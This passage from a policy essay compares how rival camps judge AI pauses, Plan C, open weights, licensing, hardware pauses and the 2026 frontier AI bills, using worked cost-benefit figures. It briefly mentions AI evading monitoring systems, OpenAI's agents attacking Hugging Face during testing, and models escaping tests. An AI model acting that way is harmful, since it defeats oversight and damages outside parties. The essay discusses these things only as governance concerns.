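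(*p*₁ × *p*₂ × ... × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*)

For example, if a model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next a probability of 1/8, their product is 1/16 and the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so companies could agree not to go below a certain value.

Perplexity is fairly easy to calculate but a poor guide to danger. A company can train a base model further to break into computers, which makes it much more dangerous without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Finke had pointed out the same difficulty with tests for lifting a cap on computing power.

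### What optimists and advocates of open models object to

Someone who agrees with Andreessen that any slowdown causes deaths would reject both plans. Amodei's father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and Amodei himself survived an early cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He has still concluded that some delay is worth it. His plan is close to Bostrom's advice to move quickly and then slow down just before the most dangerous stage.

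The economics blogger Nicholas Decker objects to companies stopping on their own. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least three years. He expects any such danger to come from AI that evades other AI systems set to watch it, and thinks companies can reduce it by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when something looks risky. They can only afford this if they have a lead and some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind them would catch up, and everyone would take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says that his views are independent.)

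That is a reasonable argument against stopping alone, but not against Amodei's second and third steps, which would also slow competitors. Three years is also a short time for the United States and China to negotiate an agreement. Decker's reliance on market power should worry technical optimists such as Belrose, who fear concentrated power more than AI itself.

Advocates of open development are suspicious for a different reason. Under OpenAI's proposal, a few large companies would agree among themselves how capable AI may become. Altman and Brockman acknowledge that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, but a start-up or university outside the agreement would have to accept its terms. Open models also make any such limit harder to enforce, because nobody can inspect every copy that people train further. If the limit didn't cover open models, they would soon pass it. Covering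 them would require governments to have the kind of control over releases that these advocates have opposed since 2023.

### Plan C

Amodei and Altman want the leading companies to slow down together. Around the beginning of November, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, addressed the harder question of what a careful company should do if its competitors won't slow down. In his post "Against SURA", he criticizes people who think the only ethical course is to "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes him as saying that SURA's supporters believe that safety-minded companies must stop even if others keep racing, that their safety-minded employees should quit, and that a safety-minded country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if its rivals don't.

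Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes one version, from the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, establish where all the existing ones are, and keep them in data centers that both countries can audit. Neither side would have to trust the other. But Alexander doubts that this will happen, and he wants to protect the chances of the alternative, Plan C. Buterin summarizes it in four steps:

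1. Safety-minded companies race to get as far ahead of the others as possible.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, those companies agree on a pause among themselves. There may be only one of them by then.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Some invented numbers show why Alexander thinks SURA could do harm. Suppose a global pause has a 20% chance of happening and would give humanity a 90% chance of a good outcome, while a race led by careful companies would give it a 60% chance. The overall chance of a good outcome is then 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%. If the most careful people quit in protest, and this lowers the chance of a good outcome in a race to 50%, their protest would have to double the chance of a pause to 40% to keep the overall chance at 66%.

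The answer changes if a race is nearly hopeless even with careful companies in it. If the race would have a 10% chance of turning out well with them and 5% without them, the protest would only have to raise the chance of a pause from 20% to about 25%. People who disagree about SURA may therefore mainly disagree about how likely Plan C is to work.

Mowshowitz accepts that a pause may never happen and considers this Alexander's best point. But he thinks people who quit while raising the alarm clearly help bring a pause about, and that developing AI faster uses up time that safety research needs. He expects reasonable versions of SURA to improve the odds of Plan C as well, though he isn't sure. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

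In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) argues that Alexander attacks the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could instead stop training more capable models, move those researchers to alignment and products, and invite others to join, then resume if nobody did. Such a pause would be easier to define than an international one, since the company would only have to describe its own teams and projects. Irving doubts Alexander's assumption that it is easier to get companies to promise to pause if others do too, because they would have to act on ambiguous evidence about their competitors' actions, which companies seldom do.

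A limited pause would use up only part of a company's lead, so it also addresses much of Decker's argument. But a company with a three-month lead would have to decide very quickly whether anyone else was joining the pause.

### Buterin's reply to Alexander

In his reply of November 28, Buterin uses Alexander's earlier ideas to argue against Plan C. In the 2010s, Alexander distinguished symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, from asymmetric weapons, which work better for good people. Logical debate is asymmetric because, under good conditions, it favors whoever is right. Buterin connects this distinction to a version of the golden rule, which says that people should treat others in ways that would improve the world if everyone did the same.

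Buterin thinks Plan C breaks this rule. Its supporters reason that powerful AI is dangerous and they are the good guys, so they should build it first, but anyone can reason this way. He says Plan C is basically the same as the openly domineering plans of some American technologists, even though Alexander presents it thoughtfully and means well.

Suppose an American company and a Chinese company each considers itself careful and the other reckless. Each wants to be six months ahead so that it can spend those months on safety. They can't both be ahead, so both speed up. They reach dangerous AI sooner, and whichever is in front may lead by only a few weeks. This can happen even if neither is selfish. Buterin suspects that most human conflicts are like this, with both sides having good reason to think they are right.

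Plan C would also give most people, such as a doctor in Nairobi, no say over what the winning company built or when it released it. Buterin thinks the AI intellectuals of the San Francisco Bay Area have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking. The pause in the plan's second step is only for companies that regard one another as safety-minded, and they would try to stay ahead of everyone else, including open-weight labs in China and elsewhere. Buterin sympathizes with these labs and has trouble taking seriously the charge that they are "distillation attackers".

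Buterin has only medium confidence in all this. He also considers how he would approach AI safety if he expected superintelligence sooner and thought open weights more dangerous than he does, but kept Alexander's earlier ethics. Under those ethics, he should support only measures he would be content to see his rivals adopt too. The soft pause he described in 2025 would pass this test, because it would shut down everyone's AI hardware. So would better air filters and more secure software, which make a rival safer without threatening anyone else. Plan A would also pass, since the United States and China would inspect each other. A lead over everyone else would fail this test, because only one group can have it.

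### Answers to Buterin

Alexander answered that he favors bargains that benefit everyone. He had said repeatedly that his first choice is a pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepts that the companies might fail to agree, but he doesn't think the better side should surrender if people try their hardest to reach a bargain and fail.

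*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's comparisons. Alexander thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender or its soldiers to desert. He wishes nobody had nuclear weapons, but doesn't think a country should give up its own while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes both American political parties but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil.

Ben Pace replied with comparisons of his own. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are raising an army to overthrow the government, so a group of citizens raises an army to overthrow the government first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy afterward. Pace asked whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a safety-minded company decides to build a doomsday device because its staff are more upstanding than its competitor's.

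Alexander's comparisons work if the main danger is that the wrong side wins, since Ukraine's surrender would hand victory to Russia. If the danger is the technology itself, Pace's work better, because a doomsday device kills everyone no matter who builds it. Superintelligence could pose either danger, depending on how much a careful developer can improve the odds. Pace's comparison with Mexico also includes a government strong enough to stop both armies, and no government has such power over both American and Chinese AI companies. Plan A, which Alexander already prefers, is meant to create something like it.

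Events in 2026 gave each side some support. The private warning about cryptography supports Alexander's position, because it depended on companies with a lead. But the Hugging Face attack happened at OpenAI, one of the leading companies, so a lead does not guarantee care. Plan C also requires somebody to judge which companies are safety-minded, and before July, Kapoor and Narayanan would have trusted OpenAI to take basic precautions.

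Amodei hopes that competitors will copy Anthropic's safety practices, and says that its strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that this approach works better when Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. The embedded evaluators in his plan easily pass Buterin's test, because every company would be safer if its rivals had them too. The export controls fail it, because no American company would want China to restrict its supply of chips.

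## December 2026: the same policy decisions judged by each standard

People with different standards of adequacy still have to judge the same models and bills. In December 2026, governments and companies faced at least five such decisions: whether to allow the release of an open-weight model close to the frontier, whether to give a new model only to defenders at first, whether to require a license for training frontier models, whether to build the means for a hardware pause, and whether to pay for defenses.

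In the table, "stated" means prominent members of the camp have taken this position. "Inferred" means the verdict follows from their premises, though they may never have discussed that exact decision.

| Decision | Technology optimists | Defensive accelerationists | Advocates of open development | AI as normal technology | Halt or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release a near-frontier open-weight model | Allow (inferred) | Usually allow (stated) | Allow unless there is evidence of significant marginal risk (stated) | Allow, cautiously (stated) | Forbid, because its training would exceed the cap (inferred) |
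| Give only defenders early access | Leave it to the company (inferred) | Accept briefly, if many independent defenders get it (inferred) | Accept only as a step toward wide access (inferred) | Useful but insufficient (stated) | Insufficient (inferred) |
| License frontier training | Oppose (inferred) | Prefer liability (stated) | Oppose (stated) | Oppose (stated) | License smaller training runs and ban larger ones (stated) |
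| Build the means for a hardware pause | Oppose (stated) | Support if liability isn't enough and the pause binds everyone (stated) | Oppose (inferred) | Oppose (inferred) | Support (inferred) |
| Fund defenses | Accept (inferred) | Support (stated) | Support (stated) | Support (stated) | Support, but not instead of a limit (inferred) |

### Why the verdicts differ

The decision about open weights became concrete in July 2026 with Moonshot's Kimi K3. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build K3 and of using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that "open source is not open season on American IP". Sanctions would come too late to withdraw the model.

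An advocate of open development would ask how much danger Kimi K3 added beyond what people could already do. Buterin also has a political reason to support open models. According to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026), he thinks they can help countries defend themselves and avoid depending on a few firms. Supporters of a halt object to the training itself, since Scher and colleagues' cap on training would rule out any model near the frontier, whether or not its developer meant to publish the weights.

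That doesn't mean they are campaigning against open models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, who favors a global pause, says he is neutral about open models. He doubts that open weights can last, but he would rather wait for that to become clear than use political capital on a ban now. He knows of a few people whose proposals are incompatible with open models, and he says they all treat this as collateral damage.

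Early access for defenders, as in Project Glasswing, fully satisfies hardly anyone. A technology optimist has no reason to stop a company from choosing its customers, but would object if a government ordered it to turn other customers away. Buterin wants defensive AI spread widely enough that no organization has a decisive advantage, so a program run by one company would satisfy him only if it soon expanded. According to EconoTimes, he also complains that the major labs' plans for sharing the gains from AI focus on their own countries. A clinic in Kenya, for example, might wait a long time to become an American company's partner. A supporter of a halt would object mainly to the model's existence, because someone could steal it or it could escape during a test.

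A license can apply to a model's release or to its training. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 Amodei compared frontier models to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wrote that if they fail to meet high safety standards, "their release should be blocked or reversed". But a release license probably wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. A training license might have, if its conditions had covered how OpenAI ran its tests. It would also give officials power over research that no one had yet shown to be dangerous, which is one reason Narayanan and Kapoor oppose training licenses.

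Buterin prefers liability to licensing, but he is open to some safety rules for developers. In *d/acc: one year later* he rejected the common claim that SB 1047 threatened open source. The bill's cost threshold would have exempted all but the most powerful models. Even Meta's Llama 3 would probably have been exempt.

In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request is compatible with Buterin's soft pause, but also with much milder measures.

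Buterin argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until someone used it. Belrose's fear of tyranny is a reason to doubt this, because whoever can switch off the world's data centers has great power even before doing so. The soft pause does have one practical advantage over export controls, because a chip that needs a weekly signature would shut down without that signature in any country. If Moonshot did use restricted servers in Thailand, export controls failed to stop it.

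Nobody in this debate has a strong reason to oppose paying for defenses. An optimist might want companies rather than taxpayers to pay, and a supporter of a halt will point out that defenses such as air filters can't stop a superintelligence.

### How estimates produce verdicts

A simple cost-benefit test helps to explain the verdicts. A restriction pays if:

probability of catastrophe × share of the risk that the restriction averts × loss > cost of the restriction

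Suppose, using invented numbers, that a catastrophe would be a loss of 100 and that a licensing system would cause a loss of 2 through forgone benefits and added bureaucracy. If the risk of catastrophe is 10% and licensing averts half of it, the expected benefit is 0.1 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, so licensing is worthwhile. If it averts only a tenth of the risk, the benefit is 1 and it isn't. Licensing breaks even if it averts a fifth of the risk. So people who agree about the risk can still disagree about the policy, because they disagree about how much of the risk licensing would avert.

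The dispute over open weights is partly about how much of the risk a ban would avert. Someone who puts the risk from open models at 10% might support a ban enforced by both China and the United States, because it could avert half of that risk. The same person should oppose a ban that covered only American companies if it would avert just a tenth of the risk, since everyone could still download the latest Kimi model.

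Technology optimists dispute the other numbers too. At Belrose and Pope's estimate of 1%, even a restriction that removed the entire risk would be worth only 1, less than its cost of 2. Belrose also thinks a pause would make catastrophe more likely. If so, the share of risk averted is negative, and a higher estimate of the risk strengthens the case against a pause. Andreessen mainly disputes the cost. If delay costs 6 rather than 2, licensing fails the test even if it averts half of a 10% risk, which is worth 5. But someone who shares Amodei's 25% estimate could support licensing that averted only a tenth of the risk, because it would be worth 2.5 against a cost of 2.

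The ability to pause can be valuable even if pausing now is not worthwhile. Suppose there is a 20% chance that clear warning signs will appear. The risk of catastrophe is 40% if they do and 2.5% if they don't, which still averages 10%. Suppose also that a catastrophe is a loss of 100, and that a pause is a loss of 2 but averts a tenth of whatever the risk is at the time. Pausing now would avert an expected loss of only 1, which is less than 2, so it fails the test. Pausing after the warning signs would avert an expected loss of 0.4 × 0.1 × 100 = 4, for a net gain of 2. Since there is only a 20% chance of needing it, the ability to pause is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 today.

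Buterin could reasonably say that the chips and signatures would cost less than that. Belrose could reply that the danger of tyranny is a far greater harm. The calculation also depends on the warning signs coming early enough for a pause to help, which Cotra doubts.

### What a delay is worth

A delay is more useful if defenders work quickly. Suppose attackers will get a dangerous new ability in six months, and defenders remove 10% of the remaining exposure each month. After six months, 53% of the exposure is left (0.9⁶). If they remove 20% a month, 26% is left (0.8⁶). If no defense works against the threat, 100% is left, however long the delay.

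A government that can delay a capability's spread for only three months instead of six could get about the same protection by helping defenders make repairs twice as fast. If defenders remove 20% of the remaining exposure each month, 51% is left after three months, slightly less than after six months at 10%. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that governments should invest in resilience when they can't keep a capability from spreading for long.

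Real defenders can be much slower than this. In the seven months after Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, maintainers of open-source software patched about one in eight of the flaws it reported, or a little under 2% a month. This rate somewhat understates their speed, because many of the reports were recent. But at 2% a month, a six-month head start would leave 89% of the exposure.

These figures can supply the disputed share in the first calculation. Suppose a model would create a 10% risk of catastrophe if its developer released it today, and that the risk falls in proportion to the exposure. A six-month delay reduces the risk by 4.7 percentage points if defenders remove 10% of the remaining exposure each month, but by only 1.1 points if they remove 2%. If the delay's drawbacks are equivalent to 2 points of risk, the delay is worthwhile only with the faster defenders. People who want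 to delay a release therefore have good reason to support funding for defense too.

Neither a head start nor money for defense will help much against a threat that defenses can't reduce, such as one of Nielsen's recipes for ruin. Supporters of a halt think superintelligence is this kind of threat. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that societies can defend against most of AI's dangers, so the same reasoning leads them to nearly the opposite conclusion.

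### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject these sums

Narayanan and Kapoor would not base policy on calculations like these. They think that nobody has good grounds for the probability used, and that a restriction might even increase the risk.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a moral objection in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. A licensing system and a program to develop defenses might have the same expected benefit, but only licensing stops people from doing something they were free to do. Narayanan and Kapoor see no clear way to put a number on that loss of freedom. They add that some people regard extinction as an almost unlimited loss because it would prevent all future lives, and that calculations with infinite losses tend to lead to absurd conclusions. For example, if the loss is infinite, any restriction that reduces the risk passes the test, even if the risk is one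 in a trillion.

They use the two tests behind their case for resilience rather than adding up costs and benefits. A policy should be robust to wrong assumptions, and citizens with very different beliefs should be able to accept the reasons for it. A law requiring hospitals to keep backups of their records would easily pass both, because hospitals need backups whether the danger is a superintelligence or a burst pipe, and people can see why whatever they believe about AI.

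The fight over SB 1047 helped persuade Narayanan and Kapoor that justification matters in practice. Some of the bill's opponents were companies protecting their own interests. But Narayanan and Kapoor write that many of the scholars and advocates of progress who opposed it thought the government was exceeding its legitimate authority. The reasons the bill's supporters gave convinced only people who already shared certain beliefs about AI.

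Other researchers have tried to test robustness systematically. CFG's *AI preparedness*, a report for European policymakers, tests policies against five scenarios, including market dominance by a few companies, an arms race between the United States and China, and international cooperation. It identifies twenty options that perform well in all five. This test is more demanding than calling a policy "no-regret" because it seems sensible, although a policy that passes could still fail in a scenario the researchers left out.

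The robustness standard gives clear results for some of the five decisions. Funding defenses passes. Licensing frontier training fails because it would increase market concentration if AI is a normal technology. Releasing near-frontier open models also fails, since it isn't one of the paper's no-regret policies. "AI as Normal Technology" cautiously recommends it anyway, and so applies the test less strictly to open models than to licensing.

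Narayanan and Kapoor's demand for justification is also one-sided, because a government must give acceptable reasons before it restricts a company, but a company needn't give any before it exposes other people to danger. Someone who thinks that training a new model has a 10% chance of killing everyone could reasonably reject that risk too. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that the 10% has no basis, but then they would be arguing about the probability again, which they hoped to avoid.

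### Where the standards really conflict

The camps can't all get what they want on open weights. In July 2026, 235 companies signed a letter that Microsoft had organized in favor of open models, and OpenAI later joined them. The signatories argued that relying only on closed models isn't inherently safe, because closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. Anthropic did not sign. Willison recounts that three days later the company published a reply in which Amodei warned of cyberattacks and biological attacks but said Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights.

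Anthropic also worries that authoritarian governments will use powerful AI for military superiority or repression. It considers open weights irrelevant to this danger, since a company might train the worst model in secret and give it only to the Chinese army. So the two sides of this exchange are closer than they seem, and neither wants a general ban. An important disagreement remains, because Amodei wants the government to be able to reverse a dangerous release, and nobody can reverse the release of a model's weights.

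*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a graduated path between fully open and fully closed models, with separate roles for developers, independent evaluators and governments. The evaluators would help define the safety thresholds. Under such a scheme, a developer might share the weights with a few security researchers, then with universities, and publish them only if nobody found a serious danger. This would catch some problems early, but publication would still be irreversible, so the scheme would not settle the disagreement over dangers that appear only later.

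The other real conflict is over central control. When the White House was about to announce its voluntary testing of new models, Mark Zuckerberg warned of "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies would shape the rules in their own favor. He doubted that frontier labs wanted any open model to succeed, according to Il Foglio's *Technew fronts and unexpected alliances* (2026). The program exempted American open models, so it didn't harm them directly. His worry applies more strongly to a mandatory license, because companies can't opt out.

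People who want central control also disagree about who should have it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has argued that the United States should race to get a decisive advantage and then essentially force China to accept limits on its AI hardware. Buterin thinks this could combine the dangers of a race with those of centralization.

Buterin has also suggested keeping a powerful model closed without giving it a single owner. His "transparent sandbox" would physically split the model's weights across several jurisdictions. For example, if Switzerland, Brazil and Japan each held a third, no company or government could run the model alone. This might reassure people who fear concentrated power. But the three parts would have to exchange data constantly, which would make the model slow, and a company in the lead would have little reason to agree.

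### Where they agree, and what has become of it

The camps have much more in common on measures that reveal what AI companies are doing, or that make society harder to harm. Four of these measures have support from people who disagree about almost everything else:

- Transparency: Narayanan and Kapoor consider it helpful under any forecast. Anthropic backed transparency bills in California (SB 53), New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315), according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.
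- Incident reporting: Narayanan and Kapoor want companies to report harmful events, and Amodei wants outside evaluators to do so. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a related bill from June, which would make developers report their models' dangerous capabilities.
- Whistleblower protection: this is one of Narayanan and Kapoor's no-regret policies. SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after he vetoed SB 1047, protects employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers.
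- Defense funding: Buterin and the advocates of open development support it, and OpenAI's policy framework of June 2026 includes a national resilience strategy for biodefense, cybersecurity and computing, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports.

The best evidence of agreement across camps is still *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, a 2025 essay that Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with the AI Futures Project. It supports developer transparency, independent audits, governments that can track AI's progress, and preventing AI from improving itself unmonitored. After the Hugging Face attack, Kapoor and Narayanan added that they and the safety community share many "common-sense policy proposals" for better control of AI agents. None of this commits anyone to a particular bill, and neither Andreessen nor Belrose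 took part.

The Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 has support from the left, the right and religious groups. It calls for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI, and criminal liability for technology executives whose products cause serious harm, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). But it comes from the Future of Life Institute, which also organized the 2023 call for a pause. Major figures in Silicon Valley and the White House accuse the institute of doomerism. So although the declaration is good evidence that worry about AI crosses party lines, it does less to show that the rival camps agree.

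Agreement in Congress has not yet produced a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One measure under discussion would require transparency, incident reports and outside audits, which are among the least controversial ideas in the debate.

The proposals have become stricter, though. In June the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte drafted a bill that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The next month, Restrepo described another bill, the FRONTIER Act, as potentially the first comprehensive national framework for frontier AI (*The FRONTIER Act Explained*, 2026). By December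 Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, and two stronger bills were competing with it, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

According to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), *The strongest AI bills yet*, all three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive.

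All three bills therefore combine more information about AI, which most of the camps accept, with the power to block a model, which they dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor would probably support the evaluations and oppose the MONITOR Act's license. Belrose would ask whether the regulator could refuse a model only on narrow, measurable grounds. An advocate of open development would want evidence of marginal risk before the regulator blocked an open model, and Buterin would ask whether the military was exempt. A supporter of a halt would object that blocking a release does not prevent the training that precedes it.

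A bill that only required information would be easier for all of them to accept. But some people who used to favor that approach no longer think it adequate. Amodei wrote in June that transparency laws, export controls and data on AI's effects on jobs "are not enough", although they had long felt like all that was possible. The abilities of Claude Mythos Preview played a large part in changing his mind.

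The White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The Institute for Security and Technology criticized OpenAI's framework for presenting its obligations as a list when some can't work until others are in place, and the same criticism applies to these audits. If two auditors use different tests, for example, nobody can tell from their reports which company is safer. Companies that hire auditors before anyone has agreed on the tests may meet the deadline without making their models any easier to compare.

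Defense funding has made less visible progress, though no camp opposes it. The features that Hashim and colleagues describe as common to the three bills all concern AI developers, and none would help a hospital replace its old software.
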